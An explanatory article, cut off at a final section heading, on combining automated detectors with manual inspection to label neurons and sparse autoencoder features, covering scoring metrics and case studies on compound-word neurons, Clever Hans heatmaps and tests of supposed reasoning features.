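# Human-in-the-loop interpretability: automated detectors, manual inspection and where each fails

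## How automated detection and manual inspection are divided

Human-in-the-loop interpretability is a way of finding which parts of a neural network represent a given concept, meaning any property of the input that a person can name, such as "this text is in French". Usually, a program first ranks thousands of internal components by how well they predict the concept. A person then reads examples for the top-ranked components and decides which to accept, relabel or discard. Researchers use the remaining components to explain, monitor or change the network's behaviour, so mistakes in the selection carry over into that work.

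### Neurons, features and mixed meanings

Most of this research concerns language models, which are networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation is the number at that position for a given token, and the neuron "fires" when that number is high. A neuron that fired on every token of French text and on nothing else would be easy to interpret.

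Many neurons activate for several unrelated concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls these neurons "polysemantic". The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons in overlapping patterns. The firing of one neuron then isn't enough to tell which of its concepts is present, but the model can still recover the answer by adding up the activations of several neurons that share one concept and differ in the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cautions that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

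A common response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

where λ sets the price of each active entry. Every entry of z has its own fixed direction in the model's activations, and these directions are the SAE's features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a concept. An SAE supplies thousands of such classifiers, but somebody still has to find out what each of them classifies.

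SAE features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, but they have their own faults. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of the S feature's direction. They also report that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Both neurons and features therefore need checking, and the procedure is much the same for both.

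### From a dataset to an intervention

Researchers begin by labeling each text for the concept or collecting two contrasting sets, one with the concept and one without. They need to choose the texts without the concept as carefully as the texts with it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for units that respond to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, labeled as politicians or not, a unit that fires on all political content will look the same as a unit for politicians. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a unit that fires on any person will also look like a unit for politicians, because very few random words name people.

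The program then scores every unit. A unit has an activation on each token of a text, so the program may first reduce these to one number per text. For concepts that span many tokens, Gurnee and colleagues take the average or maximum activation. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate the share of tokens on which a feature fires at all, and treat the text as a positive when that share passes a threshold. Both methods lose detail, so a unit for French nouns and a unit for French in general can both score well on whole French texts.

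The simplest score is the difference between a unit's average activation on the two sets of texts, and ranking units by such differences is called contrastive selection. Other detectors train a probe on all the units together and rank them by the size of their weights in the probe. A sparse probe is limited to a small number of units, k. Finding the best combination takes a lot of computation because 16,384 units contain more than 700 billion different sets of three, so most detectors take shortcuts, such as scoring each unit alone. If two units carry the same information in the dataset, a sparse probe needs only one of them and may leave out the other, even if it is important to the model.

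The program keeps the top k entries in the ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen keep the best 50 feature-label pairs to balance accuracy against the number of matches. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests the top 100 features further. A top-k list has k entries even when the model contains no unit for the concept, so a full list is not evidence that the search succeeded.

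During inspection, the reader looks at a unit's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and tries to identify what they have in common. For example, a detector might select three units for French. One fires on French words of every kind, so the reader keeps it. Another fires only on French verbs, so the reader keeps it under a narrower label. The third fires on accented letters in any language, so the reader drops it as a false positive. Inspection can also split a group, for instance when some of the "French" units turn out to respond to parliamentary speeches and others to recipes. However, the top-activating examples are a biased sample of what a unit does. It may respond to something quite different at moderate activations, so careful readers check those examples too.

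*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses the same order of work outside research on model internals, applying SAEs to the analysis of text data. Statistical tests select the features, and then a person or program describes them. Language models now write many of these descriptions, a practice known as automated interpretation. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent runs the whole cycle of finding, testing and intervening, although it still needs sets of prompts with group labels.

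The last step is an intervention, because the earlier steps show only correlation. A unit can predict a concept perfectly even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probing to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the activations. In ablation, researchers fix a unit's activation at zero or at a reference value and measure what the model can no longer do. A clear loss is evidence that the behaviour depended on the unit. If there is no loss, that is weaker evidence that the behaviour didn't depend on it, since other parts of the model may carry the same information.

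In steering, the researcher does the opposite, adding a multiple α of the unit's direction v to the model's activations h to give h + αv, and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen use a variant in which they clamp one feature to a chosen value during generation and add back the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the edit changes only the chosen feature in the SAE's decomposition. If a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label has passed a test that does not depend on the texts used to produce it. The test does not establish the mechanism, because steering along one direction can affect several concepts at once.

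### Precision, recall, F1 and Cohen's d

To score a unit as a classifier, a detector sets a threshold and counts the texts on either side. True positives (TP) are texts with the concept on which the unit fires, false positives (FP) are texts without it on which the unit fires anyway, and false negatives (FN) are texts with the concept that the unit misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

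F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the unit is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French in general.

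Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the dataset. A unit that fires on 90% of French texts and 5% of all others has a precision of about 95% if half the texts are French, but only about 15% if one text in a hundred is French. Jørgensen and Hansen adjust F1 for this effect before comparing labels of different frequency.

Cohen's d needs no threshold. It measures how far apart two averages lie, in units of the ordinary spread of the data:

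d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₁ and m₀ are the unit's mean activations on texts with and without the concept, and s is the pooled standard deviation. For sets of n₁ and n₀ texts with standard deviations s₁ and s₀,

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Means of 3 and 1 with a pooled standard deviation of 2.5 give d = 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* sorts features by the same cut-offs. If both sets of activations were normally distributed with equal spread, even a large effect of d = 0.8 would mean that a random text with the concept activated the feature more strongly than a random text without it only about 71% of the time.

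SAE feature activations are far from normally distributed because they are zero on most inputs, so the scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on one French text in twenty and at zero on everything else. Its precision is perfect and its recall is 5%, so its F1 is below 0.1. With equal numbers of French and other texts, its d is about 0.32. A detector that ranks by precision would put this feature at the top of the list, while one that ranks by F1 would put it far down, so the choice of score can determine whether the reader in the second stage sees it.

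### What each stage is meant to supply

The argument for dividing the work is that programs and people have different limitations. A program can apply one rule to every unit in a model, which no person has time to do, but it cannot detect when a rule meant to identify French is picking up accents instead. Barez and colleagues list sanity checks, domain knowledge and scepticism as what people contribute. They summarise the combination as "automation provides breadth, and humans provide depth", and recommend a five-stage workflow.

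| Stage | The program's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Extract candidates | Define the scope and review the method |
| Prioritisation | Rank candidates by importance | Review the ranking and adjust priorities |
| Explanation | Write explanations at scale | Audit a fraction and review flagged cases |
| Validation | Run consistency and causal checks | Investigate failures and edge cases |
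| Synthesis | Aggregate findings into reports | Interpret the implications and decide |

People set the criteria in this scheme and the program applies them. The system also needs rules for when to call a person in, for example when a candidate mechanism is relevant to safety, and a way for people to correct it as it runs. Alongside the workflow, Barez and colleagues propose safeguards that include a blinded audit. Experts review a random fraction of the explanations, say 5%, without knowing which were drawn at random, which an automatic check had flagged and which had already passed other tests.

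This ideal is based on design principles, not on a trial comparing the workflow with an unassisted program. Practice is often less strict. The person who reads the examples may also have chosen the concept and built the dataset, may hope to find the unit, and usually knows that everything on the list has already passed the detector.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the reader. Suppose that an SAE has 16,384 features and that 50 of them track the concept of interest. The detector is good by most standards: it flags 90% of the 50 and only 1% of the rest. That makes 45 right features and about 163 wrong ones, or 208 in all. Only 22% of the flagged features are right, because the wrong features outnumber the right ones by more than 300 to one before the search begins. (This 22% is the precision of the list, counted over features. The precision of a single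 feature counts over texts.)

A person then inspects all 208 features. A careful inspector accepts 90% of the right features and 20% of the wrong ones. An inspector who expects the detector to have succeeded also accepts 90% of the right ones, but accepts 60% of the wrong ones because they find a plausible explanation for them.

| | Right features kept | Wrong features kept | Share of the list that is right |
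|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 163 | 22% |
| With the careful reader | about 41 | 33 | about 55% |
| With the expectant reader | about 41 | 98 | about 29% |

The list starts with odds of 45 right to 163 wrong. Inspection multiplies those odds by the reader's acceptance rate for right features divided by the rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, for the careful reader and 90/60, or 1.5, for the expectant one. A reader who accepted right and wrong features equally often would have a ratio of 1 and would leave the share of right features unchanged. Inspection also lowers recall because both readers reject a tenth of the right features on the list, so the final list holds 81% of the original 50 instead of 90%.

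The example holds only if the careful reader's 20% acceptance rate applies to wrong features that the detector has already flagged. These are not typical wrong features, because the detector flagged them for looking right on the dataset. Suppose that 100 of the 163 were flagged because of a flaw in the dataset that also misleads the reader, who accepts 90% of them and still accepts 20% of the other 63. The careful reader then keeps about 103 wrong features, and the share of right ones among the features kept drops to about 28%, slightly worse than the expectant reader's result.

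Manual inspection helps only to the extent that the reader's errors differ from the detector's, and the two often work from the same texts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that precision and recall are defined only relative to a dataset's labels, and that the dataset may be unbalanced or contain spurious correlations. For example, when the task is to find politicians among random words, a feature for people in general scores very well. If the reader then draws the top-activating examples from the same dataset, they will all be politicians' names, and the label "politician" will seem obviously correct. The mistake would show only in other texts, such as ones that mention footballers or novelists.

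## Case studies in which inspection corrected a detector

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched seven language models for neurons that track any of more than 100 concepts, then examined some of the best-scoring neurons by hand. Several responded to something other than the concept the detector had selected them for. This early work used only models from the Pythia family, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were much smaller than today's models. However, most of the detector's mistakes came from the choice of texts, which can mislead a detector on a model of any size.

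### How the probes selected neurons

The concepts ranged from programming languages and parts of speech to the occupations of named people. For each concept, the researchers trained sparse probes that could use at most k neurons, and they varied k. At k = 1, a probe identifies a single neuron.

To save time, the program first kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. A scoring rule then selected k of these. The researchers trained a new classifier on the selected neurons alone and tested it on examples it had not seen.

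The researchers compared several scoring rules, including the difference in average activation and the size of each neuron's weight in a probe whose training pushes most weights towards zero. Another rule, optimal sparse probing, searches for the best set of k neurons and stops when it can prove that no other set would do better. It is so slow that they gave it only 50 candidates and one minute per search. To cover a wide range of k, they used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, then repeatedly discards those with the smallest weights and retrains until only k remain.

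Choosing neurons by the difference in averages did almost as well as optimal sparse probing and took 0.3 seconds instead of 53. At k = 1, the average F1 was 0.832 for the difference in averages, 0.831 for optimal sparse probing and 0.573 for a randomly chosen neuron. At k = 8, the scores were 0.890, 0.902 and 0.755. A proof that a set of neurons is optimal covers only the texts in the dataset, so it can't rule out errors caused by a dataset that fails to separate the concept from related ones.

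As in the search for politicians, a probe can rule out a neuron that responds to other things only if those things appear in the texts without the concept. Researchers used one set of probes to look for neurons that respond to each of 21 compound words, such as "social security". For each compound, the dataset had 2,000 short sequences ending in the full phrase, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second. A neuron for the word "security" would also fire on "national security", so it would score badly. But a neuron that fired on "social security" and on a hundred unrelated phrases could get a perfect score, because the dataset contained none of those phrases.

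### Compound words

For every compound word they tested, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that separated it from its near neighbours almost perfectly. When they ran the same neurons on a much wider body of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven".

When the researchers ran that neuron on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A reader who saw only those 20 examples would have made a different mistake, labelling the neuron as a detector of a German word fragment. Other researchers had already described this kind of "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT.

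The researchers added up the activations of three neurons that all fire on "social security" as well as on other things, and the sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. A curator who judged the neurons one at a time would probably drop each for firing on too many things, and would lose the concept. Keeping them as a group is the better correction here.

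### Athletes and paper titles

Another set of probes tested for neurons that respond to particular kinds of athletes: American football, association football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey players. Each example ended with an athlete's name, and the probes used the activations on the surname to separate one kind of athlete from the other four. They found neurons that did this well.

Gurnee and colleagues then calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the model's vocabulary. Most of the "athlete" neurons fired on words related to a sport in general, including its players' names, so "basketball" was a better label than "basketball player". The hockey neuron instead appeared to be a neuron for Canada. The dataset could not have exposed either mistake, since it tested the neurons only on athletes' names. If many of its hockey players were Canadian, a neuron for Canada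 would have distinguished them from the other athletes quite well.

The most striking gap between a neuron's score and what it responded to involved a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for tokens in the titles of arXiv papers. When the researchers counted all its activations, they found that fewer than half were on paper titles and the rest were on section titles.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each paper has 10,000 tokens, with 10 in its title and 15 in its section titles, and a neuron fires only on those 25 tokens. A dataset of 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 random other tokens would contain only four or five tokens from section titles, so the neuron's precision would be above 99%. Its precision over whole papers would be 10 out of 25, or 40%. A larger random sample wouldn't help, because section titles would be just as rare. The researcher has to suspect section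 titles and add them deliberately, or look at what the neuron fires on in ordinary papers.

### What precision and recall suggest

Some mismatches between a neuron and its label are visible in the scores before anyone reads an example. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues followed up one neuron whose scores suggested a concept broader than its label and another whose scores suggested a narrower concept.

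A search for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall but low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, such as "written" in "a book written in 1920". A search for all verbs found a neuron with high precision but low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or some participles. Neither neuron matches a category in a school grammar, and the researchers warn against assuming that a model divides language into categories familiar to people.

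We can't tell what a neuron represents from its scores without inspecting it. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, but they responded to unrelated phrases rather than to a broader version of the concept. Nothing in the title neuron's scores indicated a problem.

### Unions and superposition

When no single neuron predicts a concept well but a group of neurons does, the cause may be superposition, or the concept may be a union of narrower ones, each with its own neuron. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of athlete, and a separate neuron fires on each. As a detector of athletes in general, each neuron has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an F1 of 0.33. A probe that uses all five has an F1 of 1. Superposition can produce the same jump from a poor score with one neuron (k = 1) to a good score with five (k = 5).

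Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a union from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. In a union, a basketball player activates only one of the five neurons, the one for basketball. In superposition, the neurons that share a concept fire on the same example, as the three "social security" neurons do.

This test fails when a concept is an intersection of several others. The researchers found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. If a model also had a neuron for soccer, it could represent "living female soccer player" by activating all three. The neurons would fire together on every example of that concept, just as they would in superposition, so anyone inspecting them also has to look at what else each neuron responds to.

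| Arrangement | Neurons that fire on one example of the concept | Other inputs that activate each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Union of sub-clusters | Usually one | Few or none outside the concept |
| Superposition | Several together | Unrelated concepts |
| Intersection | All of them | Inputs that share one part of the concept |

The distinction affects curation. In a union, a reader can give each neuron its own narrower label, but has to switch off every neuron in the group to remove the whole concept. In superposition, switching off the group would also disturb unrelated concepts that its neurons help represent. The arrangement may also change with model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might use one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a larger one might use separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet.

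### Checks that go beyond the examples

The corrections so far came from examining what activates a neuron, but Gurnee and colleagues also examined how some neurons affect the model's output. To find which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely, they multiplied its output weights by the matrix that converts the model's activations into scores for the next token. Neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence mostly raised the probability of capitalised tokens and lowered that of lowercase ones, as one would expect before a new sentence. However, the lowercase tokens whose probability rose most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that these neurons also help produce web addresses, a role that a label based only on inputs would leave out.

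Ablation gave the strongest support for neurons the researchers call context neurons, which fire throughout a particular kind of text, such as French, patent documents or Go code. The researchers measured how removing a neuron changed the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. Removing the French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average, while removing one neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

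The damage in the larger model was small but still concentrated in the context the label described, so the small effect doesn't show that the label was wrong. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so each may contribute less. Even so, an accurate neuron label was much less useful for changing the larger model's French.

Even these neurons had exceptions. The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons did not fire on comments within code. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have proved that any neuron has a single meaning, because a random sample would miss a sufficiently rare concept.

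Ablating single neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. The model may have computed the answer in an earlier layer, or other neurons may have supplied the same information. A search for a "falsehood" neuron failed. Probes with few neurons did poorly on a dataset of true and false statements, and accuracy reached 90% only at about 1,024 neurons. The researchers did not call even this a representation of truth. They think the probe was detecting a more general reaction to unexpected endings.

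### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

In a case from research on image classifiers, the work is divided differently, with a program grouping explanations of a model's decisions and a person judging the groups. Researchers use the name Clever Hans for models that get the right answer by relying on an accidental clue. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. A 1907 investigation found that he was reading his questioner's body language.

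*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that applies a linear classifier to a statistical summary of small patches of an image. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

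To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. When the calculation reaches the pixels, it gives a heatmap of the parts of the image that supported the decision.

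The network's heatmaps for horse photographs highlighted the horse and rider. Many of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source. Nobody had reported this flaw in years of using the collection. To test whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited images. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network.

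People had found the tag by reading individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large dataset. The researchers therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which runs as follows:

1. The program calculates a heatmap for every image in a class and shrinks it, in this case to a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
2. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, forming a network of similarities.
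3. It calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this network. If the heatmaps form completely separate groups, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups. In real data, the groups overlap slightly, so the program looks for a few values near zero followed by a jump.
4. It sorts the heatmaps into groups and presents them to a person.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. A person had to judge that the horse was a valid basis for the label and the tag was not, and that the two tag groups involved the same mistake, because SpRAy could not determine either.

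Heatmaps also showed a difference between the two classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier used hurdles as a clue, while the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. The correlation alone might suggest that both used the hurdles, because both did better on photographs that contained them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with its handling of aeroplanes. SpRAy then revealed a group of images in which the network relied on the top and bottom edges. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space by copying pixels from the border, which in aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue sky. The aeroplane score fell sharply when they filled the space with random noise instead, and rose when they added sky-blue padding to pictures of other things. The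 network didn't depend mainly on the padding, which may help to explain why people inspecting the heatmaps had overlooked it.

### Later work on spectral relevance analysis

In a follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) noted that SpRAy still required a lot of manual analysis, and extended the method to ImageNet, which has millions of images. They were also concerned about investigator bias. Tests for a named concept can find only what somebody already suspects, and reading heatmaps one by one depends on the reader's attention and knowledge of the subject. Automatic grouping reduces both problems, but a person must still decide whether a group reflects a flaw or a legitimate clue, which depends on what they expect the model to do.

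They also introduced ways to correct the model after finding a flaw. One version estimates the direction v that represents the unwanted clue in the model's activations, then replaces each activation's component along v with the average for images without the clue. This is similar to ablating a unit by setting it to a reference value. The correction applies to every image, so it can harm performance on clean images if v overlaps with legitimate features the model relies on.

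Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods on image classifiers with little training data and very strong accidental clues. Four of the methods need labels showing which images contain the clue, so the researchers ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy performed poorly when the concepts were complex or when very few images broke the usual pattern. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need the labels and works by adding slightly altered images that change the classifier's decision. SpRAy's success with the horse photographs may therefore be partly due to how common and simple the source tag was.

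### What case studies cannot show

These examples show that inspection can correct a detector, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose which cases to present. Gurnee and colleagues believe that their examples represent wider families of neurons, and they report some failures, but they describe much of their analysis as "ad hoc" and say that it took substantial effort. Without a verdict for every neuron they inspected, nobody can calculate how often a reader accepts right units and wrong ones, and those rates determine whether the reader improves a list.

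Misses are even harder to count, because a reader who accepts a wrong label has no reason to investigate further, and one who discards a useful neuron usually never learns of the mistake. The aeroplane padding is a rare example of a miss that was discovered, and only because a different method was applied to the same heatmaps.

Case studies also seldom have a second reader who judges the same units independently. One reader might describe the arXiv neuron as a title neuron with many false positives, and another as a good neuron for headings. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish neurons with several related meanings, such as knives, forks and spoons, from those with unrelated ones, such as dice and poetry. They call this distinction subjective because nobody has defined what counts as a shared meaning.

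A successful ablation of a neuron that a reader has approved doesn't show that the inspection helped, because the detector's first choice might have worked just as well. To measure what inspection adds, researchers would have to run the same intervention on the detector's original list and on the list the reader curated, and compare the results.

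## Tests that try to break automatically selected features

Researchers can learn more about a detector's errors by testing every feature it selects. They write texts that should not activate the feature and check whether it fires anyway. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for features that seem to represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (also circulated as a preprint titled *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*). None of the features they examined in detail passed, but this result depends heavily on what counts as reasoning and who decides.

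### Selecting the candidates

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each of three collections. Two contained written reasoning: s1K-1.1, which has hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and General Inquiry, which has questions from many subjects. The third was the Pile, a large body of general web text. They cut each text into pieces of 64 tokens, recorded every feature's highest activation in each piece, ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100.

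In the main experiments, the 100 selected features separated the two kinds of text well, with an average d between 0.675 and 1.043 depending on the model, layer and dataset. But worked mathematics differs from web text in subject, tone and layout as well as in reasoning, so a feature that responds to any of these could have been selected. Comparing chains of thought with direct answers to the same questions would have removed some of those differences.

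The two reasoning datasets also produced different lists of top features. In each of the six Gemma 3 layers compared, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. If the detector had found features for reasoning in general, it should have selected many of the same ones with both datasets.

### Why sparsity favours a recurring word

Ma and colleagues suggest that the design of SAEs makes them likely to pick up cues such as the word "wait". Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the active entries rather than their number. In the simplified model the researchers analyse, this penalty shrinks every entry by a fixed amount and sets any entry smaller than that amount to zero.

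The word "wait" changes the model's activations in much the same way each time, along a single direction, so its entry is large and stays above the cut-off. The reasoning around it varies from text to text. One solution uses subtraction, another tests a special case, and a third rewords the same step. This variation spreads over many directions and adds only a little to each, so most of its entries fall below the cut-off.

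Suppose the cut-off is 1 and the cue has a size of 5 along one direction. The varied part also has an overall size of 5, but it spreads over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.5 in each. The cut-off reduces the cue's size to 4, so the cue keeps 64% of its squared size. If the varied part's entries follow a normal distribution, only about one in twenty exceeds the cut-off, and the varied part keeps about 1% of its squared size.

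Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Both proofs assume that the SAE already has the right directions and that the variation has no structure of its own. A real SAE learns its directions, and one of them could represent a common step such as checking an answer. They present the theory as a reason to run the tests, whose results have to be judged without relying on it.

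### Token injection

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary web text and compared the feature's activation on 500 texts with the insertion and 500 without. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a sequence of three. They classified the feature by its largest effect across the eight methods.

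The 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and dataset, produced 1,400 list entries, with some features appearing on more than one list. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Class | Rise in activation after injection | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
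| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 (26%) |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates were at least weakly token-driven across 22 configurations, but that range fits only the 14 main ones. Including the six that used three other models and the two that used other ranking scores widens it to between 43% and 96%. These figures include small effects. Only 23% to 66% of candidates in each main configuration met the standard for a large effect.

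Choosing the best of eight methods makes a positive result more likely, but chance can explain few of these cases. With 500 texts on each side, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so an unaffected feature would rarely reach 0.2 even in eight attempts. The weak class contains real effects, though they may be too small to explain why the detector selected the feature.

The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at layer 22, mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection closed almost the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only about a third of the gap by that measure.

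Token injection tests a reasoning feature fairly only if a genuine one would stay inactive when a stray cue is added, which isn't certain. The phrase "Let's break this down" makes a step-by-step explanation more likely to follow, and a feature that represents this expectation would fire on the phrase too. Injection can show that a word is enough to activate a feature, but the feature may also respond to other things.

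### Counterexamples from a language model

The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for up to 20 features per configuration that were classed as context-dependent. Gemini received each feature's top tokens and some of its top-activating examples, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the top-activating examples that were meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

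The program ran all ten texts through the original model. If the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts was 1,000, a text without reasoning counted as a false positive when it activated the feature above 500, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative when it activated the feature below 50. The cycle repeated up to ten times and stopped early once there were at least three of each. Gemini then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

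One feature fired on passages where a writer plans an answer in the first person. According to Gemini's explanation, the feature detected "I" together with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature also fired strongly on a passage about someone stocking a break room with coffee beans. It did not fire on a subtraction problem about stickers that Gemini had rewritten without the first-person planning.

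Gemini judged none of the 248 features examined in the main experiments to be genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. None of the 117 features from the three additional models passed either. The main lists contained 364 context-dependent entries, so 116 did not go through this stage. The appendix on the number of rounds gives a total of 153 features for the main experiments instead of 248, with no explanation for the difference.

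### How much the verdict of zero shows

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature strictly. It must activate much more on reasoning than on other text, must not activate on other text that merely shares phrases with reasoning, and must remain stable when a paraphrase preserves the logic. This is a reasonable standard for the claim that a single feature represents reasoning, but it would exclude a feature that helps the model reason and also responds to the usual phrasing.

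The search for counterexamples is also weak evidence of how often a feature is wrong. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of failure, with feedback from the model, and needed only three successes. A feature that classified 95% of ordinary texts correctly could still fail. The researchers did not test features with well-supported labels, such as "French text", in the same way. If most of those had also failed, the zero would be evidence of how hard the test is.

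Gemini proposed the explanation, wrote the texts meant to confirm it and gave the final verdict, so one misinterpretation could affect every step. The researchers published all the explanations and counterexamples for one configuration, which lets readers check Gemini's work. Some of its choices are debatable. One "non-reasoning" text explains that tourists must cross a jungle and then a river to reach a temple, which many people would call simple planning. Another feature fired on a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps. The text that appears to paraphrase this passage says that shortcuts make large multiplications easier but contains no multiplication, so even a genuine reasoning feature ought not to fire on it.

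With its 64-token limit, the procedure would also have had little chance of selecting or testing a feature that fires when a model abandons a long line of argument, since such a feature may need several hundred tokens of context. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that a model might spread its reasoning across many features. Their evidence is strongest against labeling one feature "reasoning" just because it scored well on a contrast between two collections.

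### The steering test

The researchers also steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with the three features that ranked highest on s1K at layer 22. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
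| Without steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA is large, although the abstract describes these effects as "minimal changes" and a summary for general readers reports little effect on benchmark performance. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A result well below that suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer.

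The steering experiment does not show whether the candidate features help the model reason. The researchers tested only three features from one layer, at one strength, and did not suppress them. Adding any direction at twice its usual maximum may damage a model, and they did not steer with random directions for comparison.

### Reasoning features selected by vocabulary

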